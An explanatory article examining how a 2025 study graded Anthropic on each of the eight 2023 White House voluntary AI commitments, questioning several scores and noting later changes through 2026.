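# How Stanford researchers graded Anthropic on the 2023 White House AI commitments

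## The eight commitments and how the study scored them

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 companies on eight voluntary promises they made to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. The promises concern the safety and security of AI systems and the public's trust in them. The study was the first attempt to check all eight promises for every company that signed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, earned 24 of 30 points, or 80%. Only OpenAI did better, with 25 points, and the average score was about 53%.

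Two of the four authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, were at Stanford University. The lead author, Jennifer Wang, was at Brown University and Kayla Huang was at Harvard. They modelled their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an earlier project of Bommasani, Klyman and others that scores AI developers on how much they disclose. The paper came out in August 2025, the authors revised it in September, and Wang and colleagues published an abridged version in conference proceedings on 15 October. Anthropic's 80% comes from the September revision. (One paragraph of the revision still has Anthropic at 83.3%, which looks like a leftover from earlier scoring. The table of individual points adds up to 24, and the conference version has 80% too.)

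### What the companies promised

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a three-page document. In plain words, each company agreed to:

1. Red-team its models, which means deliberately attacking or probing them to find dangerous or unwanted behaviour, with its own staff and with outside experts.
2. Share information about risks, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with other companies and with governments.
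3. Protect its unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal insiders. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever copies them can run it.)
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, for instance through a bug bounty.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, through watermarks or records of where the content came from.
6. Publish reports on what its models can do, where they fall short, and which uses are and aren't appropriate.
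7. Prioritise research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change, and support education about AI.

Some commitments are much more specific than others. The White House listed five areas for red-teaming: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; models that use tools or control physical systems; models that copy themselves; and societal risks such as bias. The seventh commitment addresses children's safety only with the phrase "protecting children", which it doesn't explain.

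Anthropic signed in the first round, on 21 July 2023, with Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple was the last to join, on 26 July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

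The commitments cover less than the list suggests. Where a commitment mentions particular models, the July 2023 text covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which the White House defined as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. Anthropic's model-specific promises therefore applied only to later models stronger than anything then on the market, and not to Claude 2, its own model at the time. For the September signatories, the White House changed the scope to each company's own most advanced model. That was probably necessary, since a company that never built anything stronger than GPT-4 would otherwise have had no model to red-team.

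The White House set no penalties for breaking the commitments and no system for monitoring them. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the first signing that the pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies intended to follow them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody rescinded the voluntary commitments, as Wang and colleagues point out in the conference version.

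### From a promise to a point

The White House text does not specify how much a company must do to meet each commitment. For example, a company that promises to red-team its models could spend a weekend or a year on it and satisfy the wording either way. To make the eight commitments scorable, Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question tied to an excerpt from the text. Third-party reporting (the fourth commitment) has two indicators, public reporting (the sixth) has seven, and the others fall in between.

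A company gets a 1 on an indicator if the researchers found public documentation from the company sufficient to show it did what the excerpt asks, and a 0 otherwise. The researchers acknowledge that binary scoring loses information, but they wanted narrow questions that leave scorers less room for subjective judgment.

The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 decisions. They first collected each company's main documents: blog posts, press releases, research papers, usage policies, safety frameworks and model cards (the technical summaries that developers publish with a model). Then they ran an automated search for every pair of company and indicator, using Perplexity, a search engine built on a language model. They asked it what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit the indicator, with links. The researchers read the linked documents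 themselves, and they describe Perplexity as a supplement to their manual search.

The researchers counted only evidence that was available by 31 December 2024 and that the company had deliberately disclosed, which ruled out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They didn't always apply the disclosure rule strictly. Several points for information sharing rest on pages from NIST, the federal standards agency, or from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. For indicators about a specific model, they assessed one flagship model per company. Anthropic's was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was much more capable than Claude 2 and so falls within the July 2023 scope on a plain reading.

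Two authors then scored all 480 pairs independently, giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed about three quarters of the time. Where they didn't, all four authors discussed the case and settled on a final score. The authors worked out the detailed criteria for each indicator during scoring, partly in response to these disagreements. That is a sensible way to deal with vague text, but it means the criteria were partly based on the same hard cases they were used to decide.

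Splitting a commitment into separate indicators can also change what it requires. In the fourth commitment, the companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting flaws, *or* to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs. The researchers scored each half as a separate indicator. Google and Meta had extended their existing programs to AI, which satisfies the commitment as the White House wrote it, but each got only one of two points. Eight of the 16 companies did at least one of the two things, so the average for this commitment would have been 50% if either had earned full marks, compared with 34% in the study. Anthropic got both points, so it would have had full marks under either method.

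The indicator "empower trust and safety teams" shows how the study turned a commitment's wording into a score. (A trust and safety team deals with harmful uses of a company's products.) It comes from part of a sentence in the seventh commitment: "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The White House did not explain what empowering a team involves, so the researchers wrote a criterion with two parts. The company has to mention a trust and safety team explicitly, and its documents have to show that the team has enough resources and authority to monitor and address risks such as bias and misinformation.

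Only Google and Inflection passed. Google's trust and safety team carries out ethics reviews and impact assessments before a launch, and Inflection had authorised its safety team to block malicious actors. The justifications for both scores are about authority and neither mentions money or staff, so in practice authority seems to have been enough. OpenAI and Anthropic each got a 0. OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee, but the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team. Anthropic had made faster safety work a company-wide goal, but the researchers found nothing about the powers of its trust and safety team.

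That is fairly strict, but the authors were lenient on commitments this vague. They gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child abuse, even though it also encrypts messages end to end, which keeps anyone from spotting child sexual exploitation in them. The authors doubt whether commitments this general mean much.

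### What a zero means

The main objection to the study, which Wang and colleagues raise themselves, is that a company could keep its word without leaving a public trace and get the same 0 as if it had done nothing. For example, Anthropic still scores 0 if its trust and safety team can stop any launch it dislikes but the company has never written about it. Wang and colleagues note that the companies never promised to make such information public, except under the sixth commitment, on public reporting.

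The paper slightly overstates the case against itself. In the first commitment, the companies also promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in their transparency reports. Adding the three red-teaming indicators to the seven on public reporting gives ten on which a signatory had agreed to publish something relevant. This doesn't weaken the objection for Anthropic, which got all ten of those points. Its six zeros are all in areas where it had not promised to publish anything.

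The researchers reply that it is appropriate to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the promises were public and high-profile and the companies have spoken in favour of transparency. They add that the rule is fair between companies, since each controls its own score by deciding what to publish. They also think most companies could disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

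The researchers accept that a company may have a reason to stay silent about its weight security and its programs for detecting insider threats, because a detailed account of how it guards its weights would help people who want to steal them. They also accept that a company may not be free to reveal what it has shared with a government or a competitor. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, which the researchers take as a sign that the others could disclose more too. That seems right for questions this coarse, because a company can confirm that it has an insider threat program without explaining how the program works.

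Only one of Anthropic's six zeros concerns model weights, and secrecy is a weaker excuse for the others. Three of those come from the eighth commitment, which includes education for workers and citizens, and an education program is of little use if people can't find out about it.

The reply justifies grading companies on disclosure, but a 0 still doesn't show that a company did nothing. Anthropic's 80% is best read as the share of indicators for which it had published evidence that satisfied the paper's four authors by the end of 2024.

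A score of 1 has the opposite weakness, because the evidence for it is usually the company's own account. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, Grant Fergusson of the digital policy group EPIC complained that outsiders don't know the results of the companies' red-teaming or exactly what they test for. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety efforts, told Transformer that most companies technically met most of the commitments but often implemented them weakly. The wording on bug bounties, for example, is so loose that a program could exclude many problems with the models themselves and arguably still comply. Wang and colleagues' criteria partly address this by requiring a new bounty to cover the flagship model and reward reports of safety issues, but they don't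 provide a way to check whether a company's practices match its published description.

Others have tried to fill gaps in the public record by asking the companies directly. Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* contacted the seven original signatories for the first anniversary of the commitments, and six answered. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, supplements public documents with a survey when it grades AI companies. Five of the nine companies in its 2026 report completed the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Surveys therefore add some information, but it is self-reported and comes mostly from companies that are willing to talk anyway. Wang and colleagues prefer to make disclosure part of the commitments, with each company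 publishing a report six months after signing on what it did for each one. They cite a web page on which Anthropic matches its voluntary commitments to its actions as a good example of such communication, but add that the page doesn't settle whether Anthropic meets their standard.

### Anthropic's score on each commitment

Anthropic got full marks on five commitments, lost one point on weight security, and did worse than the average company on the last two. Each indicator counts equally toward the overall score, so the seven on public reporting make up 23% of it and the two on third-party reporting make up less than 7%.

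Anthropic scored 100% on provenance because its flagship model produces no audio or images, and the authors give the point by default when they judge that a provenance indicator doesn't apply. The 23% average on weight security includes a perfect score for Palantir, which also got its points by default because, to the authors' knowledge, it doesn't develop frontier models. With Palantir at zero, the average would be 17%, the figure still in the paper's abstract.

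| Commitment | Anthropic's points | Anthropic's score | Average of all 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 100% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | 100% | 53% |
| Model-weight security | 2 of 3 | 67% | 23% |
| Third-party reporting | 2 of 2 | 100% | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 of 4 | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | 100% | 64% |
| Societal-risk research | 2 of 4 | 50% | 55% |
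| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | 0% | 35% |

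## Where Anthropic received full marks

Anthropic earned 20 of its 24 points on the five commitments where it scored 100%. The points for public reporting are well supported. But Anthropic received the four provenance points for not making images or audio, and the reason Wang and colleagues gave for one of the red-teaming points doesn't support it.

### Red-teaming

The three red-teaming indicators measure whether a company's own staff test its models, whether outside experts also test them, and whether the testing covers every risk on the White House's list.

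To pass the internal red-teaming criterion, a company had to distinguish this work from external red-teaming and cover at least misuse, societal risks and national security. Anthropic did both in *Challenges in Red Teaming AI Systems*, a 2024 post about its testing before deployment. Several companies failed because they hadn't named the risks. Salesforce had run 19 internal exercises but got a 0 because the researchers found no evidence that these covered the three areas.

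For external red-teaming, the researchers wanted a structured exercise and a description of what the outside team did. They credited Anthropic with bringing in biosecurity experts and taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. The sources for both date from 2023, so they can't cover tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024. Under the White House text, outside experts should test "all major public releases" within scope, but the researchers didn't apply this strictly to any company. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for the 2023 challenge alone. Anthropic probably deserved its point anyway, since it had agreed in 2024 to give new models to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body within NIST, before their release.

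The indicator on coverage is harder to defend. It requires full coverage of the White House's five risk areas, and only Anthropic and OpenAI passed. These are the reasons the study gives for them and for five companies that failed:

| Company | Point | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | Red-teaming covers national security, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks), and trust and safety |
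| OpenAI | 1 | The document published with its o1 model shows full coverage |
| Google | 0 | Nothing on system interaction and tool use |
| Microsoft | 0 | Nothing on model autonomy and self-replication |
| Amazon | 0 | No evidence on self-replication or tool use |
| Meta | 0 | No evidence on self-replication or tool use |
| Nvidia | 0 | Too little on areas such as CBRN and cyber capabilities |

Anthropic's entry mentions neither tool use nor self-replication. If the researchers had judged Anthropic on this entry alone, it would have failed the same test that Google did.

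Other evidence in the study fills some of the gap. In grading public reporting, the researchers credit Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet addendum (a supplement to the Claude 3 model card) with evaluations of cybersecurity risks and of "autonomous replication and adaption". That covers self-replication, if an evaluation counts as red-teaming. But when IBM's technical report described evaluations in many risk areas, the researchers ruled that these didn't amount to a detailed red-teaming regime with full coverage.

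None of the study's entries for Anthropic mentions red-teaming of tool use. Testing whether a model can copy itself to another machine presumably involves some tools, so the addendum may partly cover this. The gap matters for this model in particular because Anthropic released the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet together with computer use, which lets the model operate a computer. In an August 2025 account of its safeguards, Anthropic wrote that before the 2024 US election it had set up monitoring for election-related requests, and systems to steer Claude away from registering web domains or posting on social media. However, the indicator is about red-teaming rather than safeguards like these.

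Judging by their published reasons, the scorers treated Anthropic more leniently than the four big companies that lost the point for missing one or two of the five areas. The scorers may have read material they didn't mention, and Anthropic may well have tested all five areas.

### Information sharing

For this commitment, the researchers gave companies credit only for sharing non-public information. They gave Meta no credit, for example, for publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations, though Meta argues that this met the commitment. Because the researchers could use only public evidence, they could usually check that a channel for sharing existed but not what a company had sent through it.

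The point for sharing with government requires a "sustained and proactive mechanism" whose main purpose is AI trust and safety. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to get it, through their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Under these, the institute gets access to new models before and after release so that it can assess their risks. The researchers did not accept looser contact with government:

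- Cohere and Stability AI had taken part in a Senate forum on AI, but they hadn't initiated it and it wasn't ongoing.
- Microsoft, Meta and Scale AI sell services to the federal government, but they haven't disclosed what information about their models changes hands.
- Nvidia was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on identifying AI-generated images, which isn't the same as sharing what it knows about the risks of its own models.

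This is one of the better-founded distinctions in the study. An agreement that lets government staff test a model before its public release is much more useful for safety than a sales contract or a hearing. The evidence is an announcement of the agreement, which doesn't show what the institute learned. But the companies promised only to "work toward" information sharing, and a signed agreement seems enough for that. The arrangement also continued after the Biden administration ended. In July 2026, Anthropic still listed the institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as an independent tester of its models.

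Anthropic's other three points come from memberships. One is for joining a forum that develops safety standards. All 16 companies received it because they belong to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST set up. The other two are for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Anthropic and the other five members of the Frontier Model Forum received both for their membership.

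The researchers were stricter about the consortium than about the Frontier Model Forum. They gave no company a point for sharing risk information through the consortium, because they weren't sure that this happens there. They awarded the same point for the Frontier Model Forum solely because it "shares information as desired", citing the forum's own website. One reason to treat the two differently is that the criterion requires a forum that restricts who can join and what members do with the information, which fits an association of six frontier developers better than a large consortium. But this doesn't prove that Anthropic told its competitors anything, and a member that never disclosed a risk would have received the same two points.

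### Third-party reporting

Both points for this commitment rest on one page that Anthropic published in August 2024, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. Anthropic got the first point because it runs an invite-only program that rewards people for finding safety issues in its models. It got the second for expanding that program to universal jailbreaks, which are methods that each get past a model's safeguards on many topics.

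An invite-only program can meet the first criterion, which requires outside participation but doesn't say anyone may join. The company also has to publish enough for people to judge what the program does and how to take part. Cohere also had an invite-only bounty, but it failed this requirement because the researchers found too little information to evaluate the program. Inflection passed with a closed pilot.

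The second point is more debatable. The White House text refers to including AI systems in "existing bug bounty programs", which most naturally describes a company that already pays for reports of ordinary software flaws and starts paying for AI flaws too, as Google and Meta did. Anthropic got the point for widening a bounty that already covered AI models, because Wang and colleagues count new categories of vulnerability as an expansion. Inflection, which had started a bounty for its AI but had no earlier program to expand, got a 0. The second point doesn't affect whether Anthropic kept its promise, since the White House asked for only one of the two.

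Anthropic still runs bounties but now describes them differently. In August 2025, it had private programs for vulnerabilities "in our models" and for security flaws. By July 2026, it mentioned programs for security flaws and for its classifier systems, the filters that detect harmful requests and answers. Anyone can also report a jailbreak by email.

### Watermarking and provenance

Four of the indicators cover watermarks or similar records for audio, the same for images and video, a tool for recognising the company's own output, and work with others on a technical standard. Anthropic got all four points by default, since its flagship model doesn't generate audio or images. Seven other companies got all four points the same way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such companies satisfy the indicators "vacuously".

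Giving points by default is reasonable if the question is whether Anthropic broke a promise. Anthropic agreed to mark the audio and images its systems create, which requires nothing of a company whose systems create neither. The default is less reasonable if readers take the score as a measure of what Anthropic has done, because four of its 24 points reflect no work.

The default is hardest to justify for the fourth indicator, because a company can help develop a standard without having its own image model. Under the White House text, companies do this "as appropriate", which gives a text-only developer some leeway, but the researchers could have looked for evidence instead of skipping the question.

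It is less clear whether the default would still be right in late 2026. In August 2025, Anthropic said that Claude produced text and text-to-speech voice, but no images or video. In July 2026, Anthropic still listed text and voice, but wrote that Claude doesn't generate images or video "of people". It also dropped an earlier remark that it doesn't currently provide image outputs.

The voice feature probably doesn't change the score. The researchers do treat speech as audio, since Microsoft got its audio point for watermarking synthetic speech, but the White House text exempts the default voices of AI assistants. Images could matter more. The new wording allows for pictures of things other than people, and if Claude makes realistic ones, the watermarking promise applies to Anthropic. Anthropic reports no watermark of its own, but says it has worked with industry and academia to follow developments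 in watermarking and is preparing to comply with the relevant laws by their deadlines. A scorer who applied the 2024 criteria to that statement would probably give no points for watermarking or for a detection tool.

### Public reporting

This is Anthropic's strongest result. It was the only company to get all seven points, each based on a document about its models.

The Claude 3 model card covered three of the seven items: limitations (under "areas for improvement"), intended uses, and unintended uses. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet addendum covered the other four with benchmark results for the model's capabilities, evaluations of autonomous replication and cybersecurity, tests for discrimination and stereotype bias, and results from red-teaming with both images and text.

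Three of the points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from a card written for its predecessors. That seems fine, since the Claude 3.5 Sonnet addendum supplements that card. The researchers were at least as flexible with other companies. Google's point for intended uses cites a model card for Gemma, a separate family of open models, although Google's flagship in the study was Gemini.

Anthropic got all seven points, while four other companies got six. Amazon and Google described their adversarial testing but didn't publish the results. IBM and Nvidia published safety evaluations, but none for CBRN, and the criterion requires tests for severe risks such as CBRN and child safety. Publishing results is more demanding than announcing that red-teaming took place, because outsiders can then see at least some of what the testers found.

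OpenAI got only five points. It lost one on appropriate uses because its usage policies list prohibited uses but don't describe what the models are for. It lost another on limitations because the o1 system card (OpenAI's name for a model card) discusses several safety challenges but, in the researchers' view, isn't a "comprehensive description" of the model's limitations.

The zero for limitations looks harsh, because the written criterion requires only limitations specific to the company's model, not a comprehensive account. Google passed with a short section at the end of a technical report, and Cohere by listing the languages its model supports. The zero for appropriate uses is easier to defend, although Palantir and Scale AI got that point for describing what their products do, and a product announcement for o1 might have met the same standard.

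The researchers seem to have graded OpenAI generously on societal risks. Meta lost the point because its model card covered cybersecurity, child safety and CBRN but not fairness or bias, while OpenAI got it for assessing CBRN risks and effects on different occupations. Anthropic's addendum has results on discrimination and bias, which is what the White House text asks for, so Anthropic earns the point under either standard.

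According to Anthropic's July 2026 account, the company now publishes risk reports every three to six months, explaining why it decided to continue developing and deploying its models despite the risks. These reports go well beyond what the seven indicators require.

### The page that tracks Anthropic's commitments

Wang and colleagues think all major AI companies could copy Anthropic's web page that matches its commitments to its actions. They like that the page deals with overlap between sets of commitments. For example, a promise to test models for risks appears in the White House commitments and in later ones from the G7 and the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

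In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that follows AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 White House commitments from this page. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) covered the discovery. The deleted text included promises to share information on managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination, while the White House commitments against image-based sexual abuse stayed up. The timing looked bad because President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI shortly before.

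Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to the Midas Project that the deletion "isn't a change in substance". He wrote that Anthropic still followed the White House commitments and was working on a fix. Anthropic did restore the commitments, and its version of 28 August 2025 lists them fourth among eight sets. The restoration supports Clark's account but doesn't show whether the deletion was an accident. The deletion didn't affect the grade, which is based on earlier evidence.

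The restored version of the page still doesn't match Anthropic's actions to the White House commitments, which is the feature Wang and colleagues praised. Most sections end with a line of "related commitments". In August 2025 these lines named the G7 code of conduct, the Seoul commitments and several others, but not the 2023 White House commitments. The same was true in July 2026. Readers can find what Anthropic has done about red-teaming or bug bounties, but they have to work out for themselves which of the eight promises it belongs to.

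## Where Anthropic lost points

Anthropic scored zero on one of the three indicators for model-weight security, two of the four for societal-risk research, and all three for society's greatest challenges. The zero on privacy looks like a mistake, and the zero on access to weights comes from an uneven standard. The other four zeros are easier to defend.

| Indicator Anthropic missed | Companies that got the point (of 16) | Other Frontier Model Forum members that got it (of 5) |
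|---|---|---|
| Limiting access to model weights | 4 | 3 |
| Empowering trust and safety teams | 2 | 1 |
| Advancing privacy | 10 | 5 |
| Research on society's greatest challenges | 9 | 4 |
| Education and training | 8 | 5 |
| Helping citizens understand AI | 0 | 0 |

### Access to model weights

Anthropic got the points for protecting its weights against hackers and for having an insider threat program. It was the only company to earn the insider threat point with evidence, since Palantir got it by default.

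The third point requires a company to restrict access to its weights to authorised staff who need them for their role. Restrictions on data or code don't count. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic a 0 because, in their reading, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safety and security measures to what its models can do, discusses access management tools but doesn't specifically apply them to weights.

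The study's table names this policy, but for all three indicators it cites Anthropic's July 2023 blog post *Frontier Model Security* instead. In the post, Anthropic recommends "two-party control" for every system that developers use to build, train, host or deploy frontier models. Nobody has standing access to critical systems. An employee who needs access has to ask a coworker and give a business reason, and gets it only for a limited time. Anthropic wrote that it was implementing these controls.

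That comes close to meeting the criterion, but the post doesn't limit access to particular roles. It also doesn't mention an insider threat program at Anthropic, so it doesn't support the point the researchers based on it. Another Anthropic page, *Security controls including securing model weights*, adds no detail and refers readers to a blog post, apparently the same one.

The policy itself has better evidence for both points. In its first version, from September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". This wording comes from the promise in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), so it fits the criterion very closely. But Anthropic dropped it from the second version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024 and was in force at the study's cut-off. The security standard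 for Anthropic's models at the time still called for an insider risk program that ties access to job roles, and for strict rules on where the company may keep copies of weights, but it didn't say that access to the weights depends on a person's job. If the researchers read only the second version, their description of it is accurate.

The 2023 sentence was arguably only a promise, and the researchers gave Meta a 0 on this indicator and on insider threats because it had stated an intention without showing that it had acted on it. But Anthropic's insider threat point has the same weakness, since both versions of the policy say what an insider risk program "should" do, not quite that Anthropic runs one. It is difficult to see why such text would be enough for one indicator and not for the other.

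The bigger problem is how the researchers treated other companies. These are the reasons they gave:

| Company | Point | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | Built a service that manages access to sensitive resources, including model weights |
| Google | 1 | Access controls ensure that only necessary personnel have access for business purposes |
| Microsoft | 1 | Strong identity and access controls on its AI technology, with logs of access requests |
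| Cohere | 0 | Limits access to cloud infrastructure and sensitive tools to employees who need it for their role, but this isn't the same as securing weights |
| Inflection | 0 | Restricts access to data and code, but not to weights specifically |

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft got the point, but only OpenAI's entry mentions weights. Google's entry cites a general document on how the company protects its production services, and is no more specific than Cohere's. The objection to Cohere and Anthropic applies equally to Google and Microsoft, unless the documents behind their scores mention weights and the researchers left that out.

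Anthropic has since published much more about how it protects its model weights. When it introduced stricter protections in 2025, it described more than 100 security controls in *Activating ASL3 Protections*. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limits how much data can leave the systems that store the weights, which makes it harder to steal something as large as a model. In an accompanying report, Anthropic said it might change these measures, or turn them off if it determined that a model didn't need them.

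The 2024 policy lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers that the stricter protections should stop. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this includes espionage teams at the companies that host Anthropic's weights. A developer's weights can be no safer than its computing providers make them, and the author thinks Anthropic probably couldn't withstand an attack from inside one of those providers. A commenter replied that this threat is outside the policy's scope, which the author disputed. The argument bears on Anthropic's wider promise to protect the weights, but not on the missed indicator, which is about Anthropic's own staff.

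### Trust and safety teams

Anthropic got two of the four points for societal-risk research. It earned one for its research on AI safety, including work on understanding what happens inside models. It earned the other for protecting children, based on its reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

Anthropic missed the point for empowering a trust and safety team because the researchers found nothing about such a team's powers. Under Anthropic's published 2024 policy, the CEO and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company can deploy a model, and staff can report violations to the officer anonymously. But the officer's task is to reduce catastrophic risk, for example from models that help people make biological weapons. The criterion is about a team that addresses risks such as bias and misinformation, so the researchers had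 good reason not to count these arrangements.

Anthropic's Safeguards team is a better candidate for the point. In an archived version of its commitments page, Anthropic wrote that this team tests models on topics covered by its usage policy, and that in-house experts monitor public forums for patterns of abuse. The company can restrict or remove accounts that break its rules. Inflection got the point because its safety team was authorised to block malicious actors, which isn't very different.

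However, the page doesn't make clear whether the Safeguards team itself decides to remove an account. Its date is also unreliable. Anthropic marked it as last updated on 19 November 2024, but it mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project the company launched in February 2025, so some of the text must have been written after the study's cut-off. The 0 seems fair on this evidence, although one clear sentence about the team's authority might have changed it.

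By July 2026, Anthropic had added an explanation of how employees can raise concerns. They can report potentially harmful uses of its services through an emergency system, suggest safety improvements in a general forum, and report violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously. Anthropic also wrote that its Safeguards team tests models with outside experts. None of this gives the Safeguards team authority over a launch, which Google's trust and safety team had demonstrated through its reviews.

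### Privacy

For the privacy point, a company's efforts have to concern either what a model generates in response to prompts or how the company stores user data. The researchers gave Anthropic a 0 with the comment "No relevant evidence found."

This point wasn't hard to get. OpenAI received it for a consumer privacy page explaining how it aims to minimise personal information in its training data and its models' answers. Meta received it for publishing a privacy guide to generative AI and expanding its privacy teams. Cohere's entry mentions privacy research and membership of an industry coalition on AI security.

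Anthropic had a stronger policy than the one OpenAI got credit for. On the archived page, Anthropic wrote that by default it did not train its generative models on users' prompts or outputs, including those from the free version of Claude. Not training on users' conversations removes one of the main ways a model could learn their private details and repeat them to someone else. Because the page's date is uncertain, the page also can't prove that this exact statement was online before 2025.

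Anthropic also published Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude while protecting their privacy, in December 2024, a few weeks before the cut-off. Clio analyses users' conversations, so it seems relevant to a criterion about user data, but the researchers gave no sign of having considered it. One could argue that Clio gave Anthropic a new use for those conversations and didn't make anyone's data safer.

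The researchers probably missed this material. If they had seen it and decided that it didn't count, they would normally have said so, as they did for Anthropic's courses. They looked through hundreds of documents for 16 companies and acknowledge that the collection wasn't exhaustive, partly because companies bury important documents deep in their websites.

Anthropic's policy has since become less protective. Anthropic used to state that it didn't train on users' data by default. In July 2026, it instead wrote that customers "can choose to opt-out of model training through their account settings". People still have control, but those who never look at their settings are worse off than under the old default. However, customers can export their data, and Anthropic states that it treats their content as confidential.

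### Research on society's greatest challenges

Anthropic scored 0 out of 3 on the eighth commitment, the lowest of any Frontier Model Forum member. Amazon scored 1, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each scored 2. Apple, Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI also scored 0.

The first indicator covers support for research on problems such as climate change and cancer. A company has to do more than provide money, for example by collaborating closely with researchers or giving them access to its models, and the work has to be for public benefit rather than commercial gain. The researchers found no relevant evidence for Anthropic.

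The archived page contains some evidence, but most of it is about customers. Anthropic said Pfizer was using Claude to look for new cancer treatments. Another customer, BrainBox AI, had technology that helped building operators cut greenhouse gas emissions by up to 40%. The White House text mentions both cancer and climate change, but Anthropic's customers don't count by the standard the researchers applied to Amazon. Amazon got a 0 for similar services to companies working on drug development and energy use, because the researchers considered them "commercial by nature".

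Anthropic also gave researchers free credits for using Claude and took part in a National Science Foundation pilot that gives American researchers access to AI resources. The credits were for research on AI itself, and the pilot isn't aimed at a particular social problem, so neither is a close match.

The researchers don't seem to have applied the rule on commercial work consistently. Palantir got the point for a partnership in which Tree Energy Solutions uses Palantir's software for the green energy transition. OpenAI got it for working with Color Health to speed up cancer patients' access to treatment. Both look like business relationships, and the published reasons don't explain how they differ from Amazon's. If they count, Pfizer's use of Claude arguably should too.

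The researchers also based Meta's points for research and for education on pages from 2022, which predate both the commitments and the period the researchers meant to search.

Anthropic now has projects that are much closer to what the criterion describes than a list of customers. In July 2026, it listed a four-year, $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation that combines grants, Claude credits and technical support, and includes research on vaccines and treatments for diseases such as polio. Anthropic is also developing AI agents for biologists with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. In the same section of the page, Anthropic also promotes products such as Claude for Life Sciences, which it sells to people who work on drug development.

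### Education and training

The second indicator requires programs that teach students and workers about AI. The programs should be open to everyone, last longer than a single event, and not be driven by profit.

The researchers gave Anthropic no credit for its courses on using Claude because the courses weren't aimed at students or workers, or at making AI more broadly accessible. A course on using a company's own product is also a form of customer support, and it is mainly useful to people who already work with such tools. The researchers treated other companies the same way. Cohere got a 0 for its LLM University because it was designed for people with technical backgrounds, and Apple also got a 0 for the AI coursework at its Developer Academy.

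The companies that passed usually had programs for a much wider audience. Amazon offered free courses, aiming to train 2 million people by 2025, and IBM planned to train 2 million by 2026. OpenAI had a narrower program, a free AI course for schoolteachers that it provided with the nonprofit Common Sense Media. Nvidia also had a program for educators, but the researchers gave it a 0 because it didn't target workers or the broader public. That objection could also apply to OpenAI, though a basic course for teachers probably reaches more ordinary classrooms than Nvidia's certification of university instructors.

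Anthropic would score 0 under either standard. Under the heading of AI education, the archived page lists Claude for Enterprise, a prompt library, a program for outside researchers, and startups that use Claude. Only the prompts come close to teaching the public anything, and they just show people how to use Claude.

This is probably where Anthropic has changed the most. In July 2026 it said it was working with Teach For All, an international network of education organisations, to bring AI tools and training to more than 100,000 educators in 63 countries. It has also committed an initial $150 million to Claude Corps, which will train 1,000 people early in their careers and pay them to work at American nonprofits for a year. There are also free courses for nonprofits and small businesses. Anthropic still has a commercial interest, since many of these programs introduce people to Claude, and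 the courses come alongside discounts or software packages. The researchers would have to decide how much of that is compatible with a program that isn't profit-driven.

### Helping citizens understand AI

No company got the last point. It requires a sustained effort to teach citizens about AI's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact, and the effort has to cover all four.

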